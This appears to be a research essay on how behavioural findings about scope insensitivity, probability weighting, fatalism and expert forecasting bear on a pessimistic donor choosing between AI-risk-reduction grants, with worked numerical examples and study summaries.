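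Two of his strongest examples are large surveys with face-to-face interviews, one about deposits of the pesticide DDT off Los Angeles and the other about a conservation zone in Australia. In both, people offered almost twice as much money for the larger benefit. Kahneman and colleagues object that the DDT survey mentioned only two obscure kinds of fish when describing the smaller benefit, but added the bald eagle and the peregrine falcon for the larger one, so people may have offered more because the birds were famous. This is a good objection, but it doesn't explain the Australian result.

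Much of the dispute arises because the two sides use different standards. *Estimating a constant WTP for a QALY* (Sund and Svensson, 2017) defines weak scope sensitivity as paying more for a larger benefit, and strong scope sensitivity as paying roughly in proportion to the size of the benefit. A survey can pass Carson's tests by showing only weak sensitivity.

In their own Swedish survey, Sund and Svensson asked people what they would pay for a treatment that might improve their health. The average answer was about 12,000 kronor among people who read about the smaller health gain and about 14,000 among those who read about one more than six times as large, which was not a significant difference. A tenfold increase in the treatment's chance of working roughly doubled the amount people would pay. Sund and Svensson also cite a review of 24 earlier studies, which found that people offered less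 per unit of health when the gain was larger.

The table's last column puts several results on one scale by giving the percentage rise in payment each time the benefit doubles, assuming the percentage is the same for every doubling. If payment were proportional to the benefit, it would rise by 100% with each doubling.

| Benefit | How many times larger | How many times the payment | Rise per doubling | Source |
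|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds saved from oil ponds | 100 | 1.10 | 1% | Desvousges and colleagues |
| Wilderness areas protected in four US states | 57 | 1.28 | 4% | Kahneman and colleagues |
| Size of a possible health gain | 6.2 | 1.17 | 6% | Sund and Svensson |
| Road injuries prevented in the UK | 3 | 1.29 | 17% | Kahneman and colleagues |

None of these comes close to 100%. That need not be a mistake, because the fiftieth wilderness area may be worth less to people than the first. Carson adds that many people doubt whether a government can deliver a very large project. Kahneman and colleagues reply that such explanations would favor polluters. In an early survey, Toronto residents offered almost as much for cleaning the polluted lakes of a single region as for cleaning every polluted lake in Ontario. If their answers reflected what they really wanted, cleaning a few lakes would satisfy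 nearly all the public demand for clean lakes.

The argument that each additional unit is worth less is much weaker for lives. The thousandth person would lose as much by dying as the first, so a donor who wants to save lives should want her valuation to rise in proportion to the number saved.

### Does stress make it worse?

People who expect an AI catastrophe are often alarmed, and alarm might further dull their sense of quantity. *Frozen by stress* (Li, Liu and Li, 2019) provides the closest evidence. Its two online studies of Americans compared people with higher and lower scores on a questionnaire about how often they had felt overwhelmed, angry or out of control in the past month.

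In the first study, 199 people rated how expensive a hotel room was at $138 and at $344. The researchers dropped those who rated the $138 room as more expensive than the $344 room, which left 174. The more stressed half saw a smaller difference between the prices. They rated the $138 room as more expensive than the calmer half did, and the $344 room as less expensive.

In the second study, 248 people stated the most they would pay for five Beatles CDs and for ten. Calmer participants offered about $48 for five and $59 for ten, or 22% more. Stressed participants offered about $56 and $58, and this 4% increase was not statistically significant. Even the calmer participants offered far less than double for twice as many CDs, although the second five may well be worth less than the first.

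Li and colleagues acknowledge that these results are correlations and do not establish that stress causes the insensitivity. Careless answering might explain part of the pattern. A participant who clicked near the middle of every scale would get a middling stress score and also report little difference between the prices. The answers to the stress questions in the second study were only loosely consistent with one another, which makes this explanation harder to dismiss.

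The questionnaire also measured stress in daily life, not fear of a particular disaster. Someone with money troubles and no opinion about AI may score very high, and someone who puts the chance of extinction at 95% can feel calm most days and score low. The study is therefore only weak evidence that alarmed people judge quantities less well.

### From birds to extinction risk

None of these experiments asked anyone to value a one-in-a-million change in extinction risk. Applying their results to the donor is therefore an inference, and so is any number derived from it.

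If her feelings about the grants followed the most sensitive row of the table, they would rise 17% each time the benefit doubles. A hundredfold difference is about 6.6 doublings, so the treaty work would feel roughly three times as valuable as the workshops. At the rate for wilderness areas, it would feel only 1.3 times as valuable.

If the grants cost the same, even weak sensitivity would lead her to the right choice, provided she noticed the difference. But suppose the workshops cost a tenth as much. The treaty work still reduces the risk by ten times as much per dollar, yet if it feels only three times as good, it will seem a poor buy at ten times the price. To choose correctly when costs differ, she needs her feelings to be roughly proportional to the size of the benefit, and the surveys give little reason to think they are.

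She may do better than the shoppers in Atlanta. They saw a single number and answered on the spot, whereas she can see estimates for both grants side by side, which may help. She can also divide one estimate by the other instead of relying on her feelings, and the panda experiment suggests that people who calculate respond more to quantity.

In other respects her task is harder, because she has to compare two small changes in a probability, whereas a shopper could at least picture a bird. Carson, who defends these surveys, says insensitivity to scope still tends to occur in two main areas. One is low-probability risks. The other is programmes with several outputs, such as protecting different endangered species, where people struggle to value each output separately from the whole. A donor who thinks of both grants as "working on AI safety" may have that difficulty too.

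## How do people treat small changes in probability?

The donor's two grants aim to prevent the same catastrophe and differ only in how much they reduce its probability, so she has to respond to probability to tell them apart. In *Probability Neglect* (2002), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that people with strong emotions often focus on how bad an outcome would be and give little weight to how likely it is, which he calls probability neglect.

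Sunstein thinks large differences in probability often affect what people do, but much less than they should. He also thinks people barely distinguish one low probability from another, even when they are calm.

### Electric shocks and twenty dollars

Sunstein's clearest evidence comes from *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001), by Rottenstreich and Hsee, the two psychologists who later ran the panda study. They asked people to imagine an experiment that might cost them $20, or one that might give them a short, painful but harmless electric shock, and to say what they would pay to avoid taking part. Sunstein reports the median answers.

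| Possible outcome | Payment at a 1% chance | Payment at a 99% chance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 penalty | $1 | $18 | 18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 | 1.4 |

Someone who cared only about the average loss would pay 99 times as much to avoid a 99% chance of a loss as a 1% chance. Neither group came close to that, and the people facing the shock hardly responded to the probability at all. At 99%, they offered less than the people facing a $20 loss, so they didn't seem to think the shock was worse. Yet at 1%, they offered seven times as much as that group.

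Fear may respond even less to probability than the amount people will pay does. Sunstein describes experiments in which people waited for a shock, and their bodily arousal depended on the shock's strength but not on its probability. In another study, the probability of a loss changed what people would pay for a risky investment but hardly changed how worried they felt. The donor may likewise feel the same dread after either grant and still be able to choose between them.

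The one large replication, *Many Labs 2* (Klein and colleagues, 2018), did not reproduce the original result. It repeated a different experiment from the same paper, in which people chose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite movie star. Of the original 40 participants, 70% preferred the kiss when they had a 1% chance of getting their choice, and 35% preferred it when they were certain to get it. Among 7,218 people in the replication, the figures were 47% and 51%, a small difference in the opposite direction. The page on *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* in FORRT's atlas of replications lists no other attempt.

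This result is about a kiss rather than a shock, so it doesn't directly refute the payments in the table. But Rottenstreich and Hsee explained both results in the same way, so the failure of one is a reason to trust the other less. *Money does not stink*, a later paper, gives the general idea some support. Its participants gambled with unpleasant odours and with the sums they would have paid to avoid smelling them, and they were less sensitive to probability when gambling with odours.

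### The weighting curve

Rottenstreich and Hsee started from prospect theory and did not themselves say that people neglect probability. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published prospect theory in 1979 to describe how people choose between gambles. In this theory, people multiply the value of each outcome by a decision weight, which is usually higher than the probability when the probability is small and lower when it is large.

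Most people would rather take an 80% chance of losing $4,000 than lose $3,000 for certain, although the gamble loses $3,200 on average. When the same sums are gains, most people take the certain $3,000. If people give an 80% chance a weight of only about 0.67, the gamble's loss or gain will seem smaller than the certain $3,000. Researchers put 17 questions from the original study to more than 4,000 people in 19 countries and found the same tendencies on 16 of them, according to IPS News' *The science behind human irrationality just passed a huge test* (2020).

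A common formula for the curve, which also appears in *Clarifying the role of an unavailable distractor in human multiattribute choice*, is

w(p) = p^τ / (p^τ + (1 − p)^τ)^(1/τ),

where p is the probability, w(p) is its decision weight and τ controls the distortion. If τ is 1, the weight equals the probability. Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimate for losses was 0.69, which makes the curve steep at both ends and flat in the middle. The table uses that value.

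| Change in risk | Fall in decision weight, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 100% to 99% | 5.5 |
| 99% to 98% | 3.1 |
| 95% to 94% | 1.7 |
| 50% to 49% | 0.6 |
| 2% to 1% | 2.3 |
| 1% to 0% | 4.0 |

Going from 99% to 98% counts for about five times as much as going from 50% to 49%, and removing the last 1% counts for about six times as much. With undistorted weights, every row would show a fall of one point. In tests of how people compare proportions, they also find the difference between 0.99 and 1 larger than the difference between 0.50 and 0.51, according to *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy*.

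This counts against a simple story of saturation. According to the curve, a pessimist at 99% should be especially sensitive to a one-point change, and even a one-point change at the donor's 95% should count nearly three times as much as one at 50%. Her cut from 95% to 94.9% would feel about two-thirds as large as a cut from 1% to 0.9%, whereas the preference for shares implies that it would feel about a hundredth as large.

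But the curve describes people who have been told the exact odds. The donor has only a rough forecast, which she may have rounded to "we're doomed". Sunstein notes that people tend to sort situations into "safe" and "unsafe" rather than asking how likely harm is. In insurance experiments, people treated risks below some threshold as zero and paid little or nothing to cover them, but paid far more than the average loss to cover risks above it. If pessimists have a similar threshold at the top of the scale, and treat everything above 90%, say, as certain, small measures will look worthless to them. I think such a threshold is a more plausible source of saturation than the curve, although the experiments tested only low risks.

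### Neglect or distorted weights?

Rottenstreich and Hsee proposed that the curve becomes more extreme when an outcome arouses strong feelings. The weight jumps as soon as the outcome becomes possible, then changes little until it is almost certain. Someone with such a curve could take probability into account and still offer $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a shock and only $10 to avoid a 99% chance. Sunstein and Zeckhauser point out in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* that standard prospect theory doesn't predict this, because it doesn't indicate that the ratio between two weights would change dramatically with the nature of the risk.

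Another explanation doesn't involve emotion. In *Valuing Money and Things*, McGraw, Shafir and Todorov (2010) argue that people can easily combine $20 with a probability because both are numbers, but that it isn't obvious what 1% of an electric shock is.

The best test of these explanations is *How Affect Shapes Risky Choice* (Suter, Pachur and Hertwig, 2015). The researchers asked 82 students what they would pay to avoid each of 12 side effects of a medicine, from fatigue to memory loss. Each student then made 44 choices between medicines that carried different chances of different side effects, and 44 matching choices in which the student's own prices replaced the side effects. If only the prices and probabilities mattered, the two answers in each pair should have agreed, but they did in just 55% of cases.

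The researchers then checked whether each student's choices fitted prospect theory or the minimax rule, which ignores probability and picks the option whose worst outcome is less bad. In the version without medicine prices, 95% of students fitted prospect theory for money and none fitted minimax. For medicines, 31% fitted minimax, 29% fitted prospect theory and 40% fitted neither. Showing the prices next to the side effects made no significant difference, which is evidence against McGraw and colleagues' explanation.

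Some people seem to ignore probability when an outcome is upsetting, but most participants in this experiment did not clearly do so. The researchers admit that medicines and money differ in more than the feelings they arouse. But they also found that, within each category, participants were less sensitive to probability when outcomes were more upsetting.

Distorted weights can also look much like neglect. With the average values Suter and colleagues fitted for choices without prices, a 1% chance of a side effect gets a weight of about 0.54 and a 99% chance gets about 0.96, compared with 0.15 and 0.94 for money. Payments alone, like those in the shock experiment, therefore can't show whether people distort probabilities or neglect them.

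The difference matters to the donor because a strict minimax rule would make her grants look equally useless. Extinction remains the worst possible outcome whichever grant she makes, whether the baseline risk is 5% or 95%.

### Straight lines in log-odds

Suter and colleagues used a different formula for the curve, w = δp^γ/(δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ). Dividing w by 1 − w gives δ(p/(1 − p))^γ, so if you plot the log-odds of the weight against the log-odds of the probability, you get a straight line with slope γ.

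Hang Zhang and Laurence Maloney found that such lines describe many distortions of probability, in judgements of frequency and confidence as well as in gambling. *Probabilistic Inference* gives their formula as

Lo(π) = γLo(p) + (1 − γ)Lo(p₀),

where Lo means log-odds, π is the distorted probability and p₀ is the probability at which there is no distortion. If the slope γ is below 1, people overestimate small probabilities and underestimate large ones. *Automatic and Fast Encoding of Representational Uncertainty* reports this pattern in most of 22 people who estimated relative frequencies from a series of displays, although a few people showed the opposite one. That task involved no frightening outcome, so emotion can't be the only cause of such distortions.

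Suppose γ is 0.5 and p₀ is 50%. The donor's 95% risk will then feel like about 81%, and her 5% chance of survival like 19%. If an action adds one bit, her chance of survival will rise by 4.5 percentage points, but the increase will feel like 5.8. For someone whose risk is 50%, one bit adds 16.7 points but feels like 8.6. This distortion would therefore lead the donor to overvalue a bit and the person at 50% to undervalue it.

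Zhang and Maloney's finding is about how people perceive a probability, not what it takes to change one, so none of this is evidence that safety work adds a constant amount of log-odds.

### Paying for a slightly smaller chance of death

Governments often have to decide how much to spend on small reductions in the risk of death. *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions in Global Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Robinson, Hammitt and O’Keeffe, 2019) explains how economists put a price on these reductions. The US Department of Transportation's figures imply that an average person would pay about $960 to lower their risk of dying by one in 10,000. If 10,000 people each get that reduction, one fewer of them will die on average, and together they would pay $9.6 million. Economists call this total the value of a statistical life.

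In theory, people should pay nearly in proportion to the size of a reduction in risk. Someone willing to pay $960 to reduce a risk by one in 10,000 should pay almost $960 for a second reduction of the same size, because it does the same good and the person is only slightly poorer when buying it.

In surveys, James Hammitt and John Graham found in 1999, the amount people say they would pay to reduce a risk rises much more slowly than the size of the reduction. Sunstein describes several examples. One research team found that people would pay the same average amount for insurance against risks of one in 100,000, one in a million and one in ten million. In a survey about hazardous waste, people offered less money for larger reductions in risk.

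Participants in Sunstein's own experiment were somewhat more sensitive to probability. He asked 83 law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk caused by arsenic in drinking water. Those told the risk was one in 100,000 offered $221 on average, and those told it was one in a million offered $104, so a tenfold difference in risk roughly doubled the payment. He also gave some students a gruesome description of the cancer, expecting them to respond less to the probability. Their answers leaned that way, but the difference was not statistically significant.

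Most of these people saw only one probability, but even people who can compare several, as the donor can, may not respond much to the differences. In an early survey on fatal risks that let people compare different reductions, more than 40% of respondents offered the same amount despite a large difference in probability. In a later survey, people offered only 20% more to reduce the risk of a serious injury by 12 in 100,000 than by 4 in 100,000.

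In Sunstein's example, an individual may do best to ignore a one in 500,000 risk of death, but the same risk deserves a regulator's attention if 200 million people face it, because on average 400 of them would die. The donor is in the regulator's position because her grants affect everyone's risk.

### When the baseline is higher

These surveys mostly varied the size of the reduction, but saturation depends on whether people pay less for the same reduction when their starting risk is higher.

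In standard theory, people who will probably die have a reason to pay more for a given reduction in risk, because they have less reason to save money if it is useless to them once they are dead. Economists call this the "dead anyway" effect. In the simplest version, where people leave nothing to heirs, the amount a person should pay per unit of risk is proportional to 1/(1 − R), where R is the baseline risk. At 95% that is ten times as much as at 50%. This applies to people spending their own money on their own survival, not to a donor choosing between two grants.

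Gerking, Adamowicz and colleagues (2017) found the opposite for heart disease in *Baseline risk and marginal willingness to pay for health risk reduction*. They asked American parents how likely they and their children were to get it, and whether they would buy a hypothetical vaccine that lowered the risk by a given percentage. Parents would pay more per unit of risk reduction when the baseline risk was lower. A baseline 40% below average raised the payment per unit by at least 70%.

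This is close to what we would expect if parents responded to the share of risk removed. Suppose a parent would pay the same amount for any vaccine that removes a tenth of the risk. If her baseline is 40% lower, that tenth is 40% smaller in absolute terms, so she pays 67% more per unit of risk removed. A donor who reacted this way would undervalue reductions in a 95% risk.

There are other explanations. Gerking and colleagues show that rational parents could give these answers if, for example, money is more useful to them when they are sick. Parents may also already spend money to lower their risk, and further reductions may cost more when the risk is already low. Heart disease is also often treatable, and a survey of parents probably includes few people who think they are almost certain to get it, so the survey provides little evidence about the steep part of the weighting curve near 100%.

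Earlier studies also disagree. Of nine that Gerking and colleagues cite, four found that payment per unit of risk reduction falls as the baseline risk rises, three found that it rises, and two found no effect. I don't think this evidence shows that a high baseline generally makes people undervalue risk reduction, though it may for people who think in percentages of the existing risk.

### Three different mistakes

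The donor can test whether she is ignoring probability by imagining that the treaty work would lower the risk from 95% to 45% instead of to 94.9%. If the treaty work still seems no better than the workshops because extinction would remain possible, she is looking only at the worst outcome.

Even if she misweights probabilities, her two grants are unlikely to look alike. Near 95%, the prospect theory curve multiplies every small change by about 1.8, so the treaty work still counts for a hundred times as much as the workshops. The mistake matters when she compares risks with different baselines. On the same curve, removing a 1% risk of disaster counts for more than cutting the risk of an equally bad disaster from 50% to 45%, although the second does five times as much good.

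She may also care about probability but have little sense of what a very small one means. The treaty work lowers the risk by one in 1,000 and the workshops lower it by one in 100,000, but both may just seem "tiny" to her. Visual aids can help, and so can converting the probabilities into expected lives saved: eight million for the treaty work and 80,000 for the workshops.

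## Does believing that disaster is likely make people stop trying?

People can correctly judge the size and probability of a benefit and still not act. *Fatalism in the Early Days of the COVID-19 Pandemic* defines fatalism as the belief that one's actions have little or no significant effect on important outcomes, and argues that circumstances can produce this belief in people who aren't fatalistic by temperament. A 95% forecast of catastrophe might be one such circumstance. Most of the evidence comes from studies of infectious disease, where researchers can test whether people who think infection is more likely take more care or less.

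### When one more risk hardly matters

Economists usually expect people to be more careful when a risk is higher. In *Scared Straight or Scared to Death?* (2022), the economist Jason Kerwin shows that even perfectly rational people can respond to a higher risk by being less careful.

Suppose each exposure to a disease infects you with probability x. You escape n independent exposures with probability (1 − x)^n, so your chance of infection is 1 − (1 − x)^n. If you can't avoid those n exposures, one more raises your chance of infection by

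[1 − (1 − x)^(n+1)] − [1 − (1 − x)^n] = x(1 − x)^n.

The extra exposure matters only if it infects you and the others did not. A more infectious disease makes the first more likely and the second less likely. If each exposure has probability x of infecting you and there are n other exposures, the chance that both conditions hold is highest at x = 1/(n + 1). Above that value, a higher x makes one more exposure less harmful. The table assumes four unavoidable exposures, so n = 4.

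| Risk per exposure | Chance of infection from four exposures | Percentage points added by a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.1 |
| 20% | 59% | 8.2 |
| 50% | 94% | 3.1 |
| 90% | 99.99% | 0.009 |

Someone who believes each exposure carries a 90% risk has almost no reason to avoid the fifth. If she learns that the risk is only 50%, she has a good reason. But a very large correction can take her estimate below the level at which a fifth exposure adds the most danger. If her estimate falls from 50% to 0.1%, she will see less danger in a fifth exposure than she did before.

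Kerwin applies this to HIV. The unavoidable exposures may be past ones, if someone has had unprotected sex since their last negative test, or future ones, since a condom may break. He treats the number of sex acts as continuous, which puts the tipping point at a per-act risk of 63% for one act and 22% for four.

### The trial in Malawi

Kerwin tested the model in 2012 with a survey of 1,503 sexually active adults in 70 villages in southern Malawi. In a randomly chosen half of the villages, interviewers also told people the average risk of catching HIV from an infected partner, which is about 10% for a year of regular unprotected sex, or roughly one in 1,000 per act. The median participant had overstated the risk per act almost a thousandfold.

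One to four months later, the interviewers found 1,292 of these people again. The information had lowered the average estimates of both the yearly risk and the risk per act by nearly 40 percentage points. People who received the information reported about 11% more sex in the past week than those who did not, as economists would expect when a risk seems smaller.

Kerwin then divided the participants into ten groups by how risky they had first thought one unprotected act with an attractive local person would be. In the nine groups with lower estimates, the information either increased sexual activity or had no effect, with an average increase of 15%. In the top group, it reduced sexual activity by 49%. It also raised the share of this group who said they had taken an HIV test since the first interview, by about 25 percentage points. The fall in sexual activity was larger among people who had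 been more sexually active to begin with, which the model predicts because they'd had more exposures.

The top group had only 112 people, but the result held up when Kerwin changed the measure of sexual activity or the statistical controls. A bigger reason for caution is that much of the gap came from people in the top group who didn't get the information. They reported 0.7 more acts per week than before, while those who got it reported 0.8 fewer. Kerwin thinks this rise fits fatalism too. But nobody had told them anything new, so the model doesn't explain why they became less careful during those months, and some of the gap may be chance.

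Under the model, the effect should also change gradually as initial beliefs rise, but it changed abruptly at a believed risk above 80%. Kerwin suggests that some people follow a rule of thumb that they are safe below a certain amount of exposure and doomed above it. A pessimist who rounds any forecast above 90% to "we're doomed" would be using a similar rule.

### Two infections or five

*Fatalism, Beliefs, and Behaviors During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Akesson, Ashworth-Hayes and colleagues, 2020) reports an online experiment with 3,610 people in the US and UK in late March 2020. Participants thought that one person with the virus would infect 28 others on average, while experts put the number between one and six. One randomly chosen group read that studies had found a figure of two, and another read that studies had found five. Both statements were true. A third group read neither.

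People who think a virus is very infectious may differ from others in many ways, so comparing their behaviour directly could mislead. The researchers instead used the random message as an instrumental variable, relying only on the differences in belief that it caused. After reading it, the "five" group's average estimate was about 5.1 higher than the "two" group's. The "five" group was also 2.55 percentage points less likely to say they would avoid meeting people at high risk if the outbreak was still going on in two months. Dividing 2.55 by 5.1 gives a fall of 0.5 percentage points for each additional person they thought a carrier would infect.

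The fall was 0.26 points for frequent handwashing in two months' time. The researchers found no significant effect on handwashing over the next seven days or on working from home.

These effects are on what people said they would do, and they can't continue at the same rate over a wide range of estimates. In the "two" group, 94% were already willing to avoid people at high risk, although their average estimate was still about 21. At half a percentage point per person, lowering that estimate to two would push the share willing above 100%. The method also assumes that the messages changed people's intentions only by changing their beliefs about infectiousness. Each message came with a diagram of the virus spreading, and the more crowded diagram may itself have been discouraging.

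Akesson and colleagues explain the result with a model much like Kerwin's. Let p be the chance of catching the virus even if you stay away from people, and q the chance that socialising would infect you. Staying away lowers your risk by q(1 − p). If p is 20% and q is 30%, your risk falls by 24 points. If you come to believe that both are 60 points higher, staying away lowers it by only 18 points. When p and q rise equally, a small increase in infectiousness can reduce the benefit of staying away only if your chance of infection when socialising is already at least 75%.

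### Surveys that disagree

Studies that only compare perceived risk with behaviour don't settle how common fatalism is. Several from early in the COVID-19 pandemic, in countries including the US, China and Germany, found that people who saw more risk took more precautions. A series of five British surveys over ten months found the same. *Relationship between perceived risk and compliance with infection control measures* (Bjørkheim, Hystad and Sætrevik, 2026) cites these results but reports almost no such link in Norway.

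The researchers surveyed 2,190 people four times between March and November 2020, and checked whether people followed the rules more closely when they saw more risk than was usual for them. In June and late summer, they did not. In November, when the virus was spreading more than at any of the earlier surveys, people who saw more risk than usual complied slightly less. The link was very weak (a standardised coefficient of −0.08), and it came from beliefs about the likelihood of infection rather than the severity of the illness. This fits fatalism, and the researchers suggest that people may have felt infection was inevitable, but weariness with the rules could also explain it.

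In every survey, most respondents said they followed the advice, which left little variation to explain. Some people may also be fatalistic even when the average link is near zero. In Malawi, people with moderate beliefs and people with extreme beliefs reacted in opposite ways. A survey that includes both groups can find a positive link, a negative link or none, depending on the size of each group.

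### Fear without a remedy

People may also give up without calculating anything. Psychologists who study frightening health messages often use the extended parallel process model, which Yoon, You and Shon (2022) describe in *An application of the extended parallel process model to protective behaviors*. According to this model, people who feel threatened judge whether they can do something about the threat. They try to control the danger if they think they can, but try to control their fear instead if the threat seems greater than their ability to deal with it. They may turn off the news, decide that the government is exaggerating, or conclude that whatever happens is a matter of luck.

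Yoon and colleagues cite a review of 29 studies that found mixed evidence for the model. Their own survey of 813 adults in Seoul in spring 2020 supports the model only weakly. People who expected COVID-19 to harm them seriously were a little more fatalistic, and people who felt able to keep their distance from others were a little less so. But people who thought they were more likely to be infected were not significantly more fatalistic, and all the factors together explained only 3% of the variation in fatalism.

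*Negative Affect, Fatalism, and Perceived Institutional Betrayal* summarises an experiment by Hayes and Clerk, which is better evidence that messages can cause fatalism. People became more fatalistic after reading that the pandemic was unstoppable and that efforts to slow it might do more harm than good, and less fatalistic after reading about effective ways of coping and people's connection to one another.

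In the model, self-efficacy is confidence that you can carry out a precaution, and response efficacy is confidence that the precaution works. The donor has self-efficacy, since she can pay for the treaty work, but she doubts it would lower the risk. Telling her that everybody can make a difference wouldn't address that doubt, but evidence about what such work has achieved might. In Seoul, people with higher response efficacy took more hygiene precautions, but response efficacy had no clear relation to fatalism.

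### The children out of reach

Some people lose interest in helping even when they know their help works. In *Pseudoinefficacy*, Västfjäll, Slovic and Mayorga (2015) use the title word for a false sense of ineffectiveness that comes from thinking about people one can't help.

In one of their experiments, 543 Americans rated the "warm glow" they would expect to feel after donating to a starving child, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 54.9 when they saw only that child, 50.8 when they also saw one child they couldn't help, and 47.1 when they saw six such children. Helping the first child did just as much good in each case.

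Two further experiments tested why this happens. Replacing the six other children with neutral shapes did not reduce the warm glow, but replacing them with unpleasant pictures unrelated to the child, such as a shark, did. So it seems bad feelings from any source can reduce the good feeling of helping. The donor may also feel less good about her grant if she thinks about the 94.9% risk that would remain after it.

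People who feel less warm glow from giving don't necessarily give less. In the one experiment in the 2015 paper that measured donations, 94 Swedish students gave 26.5 kronor on average when they saw a single child and 20.2 when their money would go to one of two. But they may have given less in the second case because they didn't know which child would get the money. A more recent set of studies, *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*, found that making victims identifiable changed people's feelings but didn't reliably change how much they were willing to donate.

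One of the two older findings that led to the idea of pseudoinefficacy is also in doubt. It came from a 2007 paper by Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, best known for the claim that people give more to an identified victim than to a statistical one. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness* records a 2024 replication that found no support for that claim. The replication didn't directly test pseudoinefficacy, but it is a reason to be careful with small experiments on charity.

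People also react in opposite ways. In an earlier manuscript, *Whoever Saves One Life Saves the World* (2014), Västfjäll and colleagues asked 662 students how seeing six children they couldn't help affected them. Of these students, 203 reported feeling less motivated to help the seventh child and 190 more motivated. Out of an imaginary $25, the first group offered $9.45 on average and the second $14.24. The students sorted themselves into these groups, so the second may already have been more generous. Still, a large remaining problem doesn't discourage everyone. In a follow-up, people in the discouraged group gave much more if they learned that other donors had already helped the other six.

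### From infection to extinction

Part of Kerwin's reasoning applies directly to AI. Suppose five developers each have an independent 45% chance of causing human extinction. Humanity's chance of survival is then 0.55⁵, or about 5%, which is the donor's figure. Stopping one developer for good would raise it to 0.55⁴, or about 9.2%. The gain is only 4.1 percentage points because stopping one developer saves nobody if any of the other four causes the catastrophe. With ten such developers, stopping one would add just 0.2 points.

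But a villager in Kerwin's model can decide only whether to add another exposure. She can't make the virus less infectious or undo her past exposures. Safety work can also reduce the other risks. If a treaty lowered the danger from each of the five developers from 45% to 40%, survival would rise by 2.7 percentage points, about six times the gain from lowering it for only one. So a pessimist who believes that the danger has many independent sources should look for measures that affect all of them, rather than conclude that nothing helps.

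The villager may also already have HIV without knowing it, which would make precautions against infection pointless. The donor knows that humanity is not yet extinct, so her precautions can't be pointless for that reason. This difference may matter less than it seems, because Kerwin found no significant difference in fatalism between people who thought they might have HIV and people who thought they did not. He infers that people were mostly reacting to future exposures they felt they couldn't avoid. Similarly, a donor might believe that if one company doesn't build a dangerous AI, another will.

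The conclusion that a tiny effect isn't worth the trouble doesn't carry over to extinction at all. In the table, the fifth exposure at a 90% risk adds 0.009 percentage points to one person's chance of infection, and it is reasonable to accept that for something enjoyable. Reducing the risk of extinction by the same amount would save 720,000 lives in expectation.

People who care about others can still become fatalistic. Kerwin's model also covers someone who knows he has HIV and sees no point in protecting a partner who will probably catch it anyway. Akesson and colleagues found the clearest effect on avoiding people at high risk, a precaution that largely protects others. But these precautions benefit one person or a few, while the donor's grant affects everyone.

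A danger that neither grant can affect reduces the value of both by the same factor, so rational fatalism doesn't make her two grants equal either. Kerwin's argument could justify spending the money outside AI safety, but not choosing between the grants at random.

The donor's situation also differs from the pseudoinefficacy experiments, in which a child who gets food is better off whatever happens to the other six. The treaty work has a one in 1,000 chance of saving everybody and otherwise saves nobody, so she can't console herself by thinking of particular people she has rescued. Some pessimists look for motivation in "dignity" instead.

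The remedy that worked in Malawi isn't available to her either. Kerwin could tell people that the measured risk was far lower than they feared, and they could get tested for infection. Nobody has measured the risk from AI in that way, and if 95% is about right, telling her the risk is much lower would be false reassurance.

None of these studies looked at people who expect an AI catastrophe. Some of those people, such as Soares, are still trying to prevent one.

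## Can experts judge how much a measure would reduce risk?

So far the donor has used made-up effects for her two grants. To replace them with real estimates, she could ask people who study the danger, or superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate short-range forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute has asked both groups such questions.

### A tournament that changed few minds

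In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 experts and superforecasters spent June to October 2022 forecasting threats to humanity and arguing about their forecasts. The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6% and the median superforecaster at 1%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The two groups disagreed most about AI, with the median AI expert giving a 3% chance of extinction from AI and the median superforecaster 0.38%. Few people changed their minds, although the organisers paid bonuses for persuading others.

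The format may partly explain why the disagreement persisted. In the comments on the announcement, former participants complained about messy written threads, and one recalled waiting over a week for feedback and forgetting the question in the meantime. Still, if an eightfold gap remained after months of paid argument, the donor is unlikely to settle her baseline by consulting more people.

Accuracy on short-range questions doesn't show whose beliefs about long-term risk are right, either. The tournament had 172 questions, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 to be resolved. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad as early as it did, in July 2025, and experts had given it 8.6%. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and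 accuracy had no significant correlation with beliefs about long-term risk.

The format of a question can affect risk estimates more than who answers it. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) cites a survey in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on the question's format. The estimates were much lower when people first saw example odds of rare events. An employee of the institute thought the format would affect experts and superforecasters less, but had no data on them.

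### Worlds with a treaty and the effect of a treaty

In the latest survey of the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel, from May and June 2026, the median expert put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly and 10% if it progresses rapidly. As with the panel's forecasts for 2050, the gap doesn't measure how much slowing AI down would reduce the risk, because each forecast covers every world in which AI progresses at that pace, whatever the reason.

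Suppose the great powers are equally likely to be on good or bad terms. If they are on good terms, the risk is 90% without an AI treaty and 89% with one. If they are on bad terms, it is 100% without and 99% with. The treaty therefore lowers the risk by one point in both cases. Suppose also that powers on good terms sign a treaty half the time, but powers on bad terms sign only one time in twenty. If there is a treaty, the powers are then probably on good terms, so a forecaster who reasons perfectly will put the risk at 89.9% given a treaty and 96.6% given none. The treaty causes only one point of that 6.6-point difference.

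In causal notation, this forecaster has compared P(catastrophe | treaty) with P(catastrophe | no treaty). The donor needs P(catastrophe | do(treaty)), where "do" means somebody brings the treaty about without changing anything that came before it. The error can also make a useful treaty seem harmful. If governments sign treaties only after a frightening accident, worlds with a treaty will look more dangerous than worlds without one.

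Conditional forecasts do solve a different problem, which is that a forecast can change the outcome it predicts. A forecast of rising Covid-19 infections may prompt governments to vaccinate people, which makes the forecast wrong. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) proposes giving a separate forecast for each possible response. But we can only check the forecast for the response that governments choose, so if no AI treaty is signed, we won't find out whether the forecast for a world with a treaty was right.

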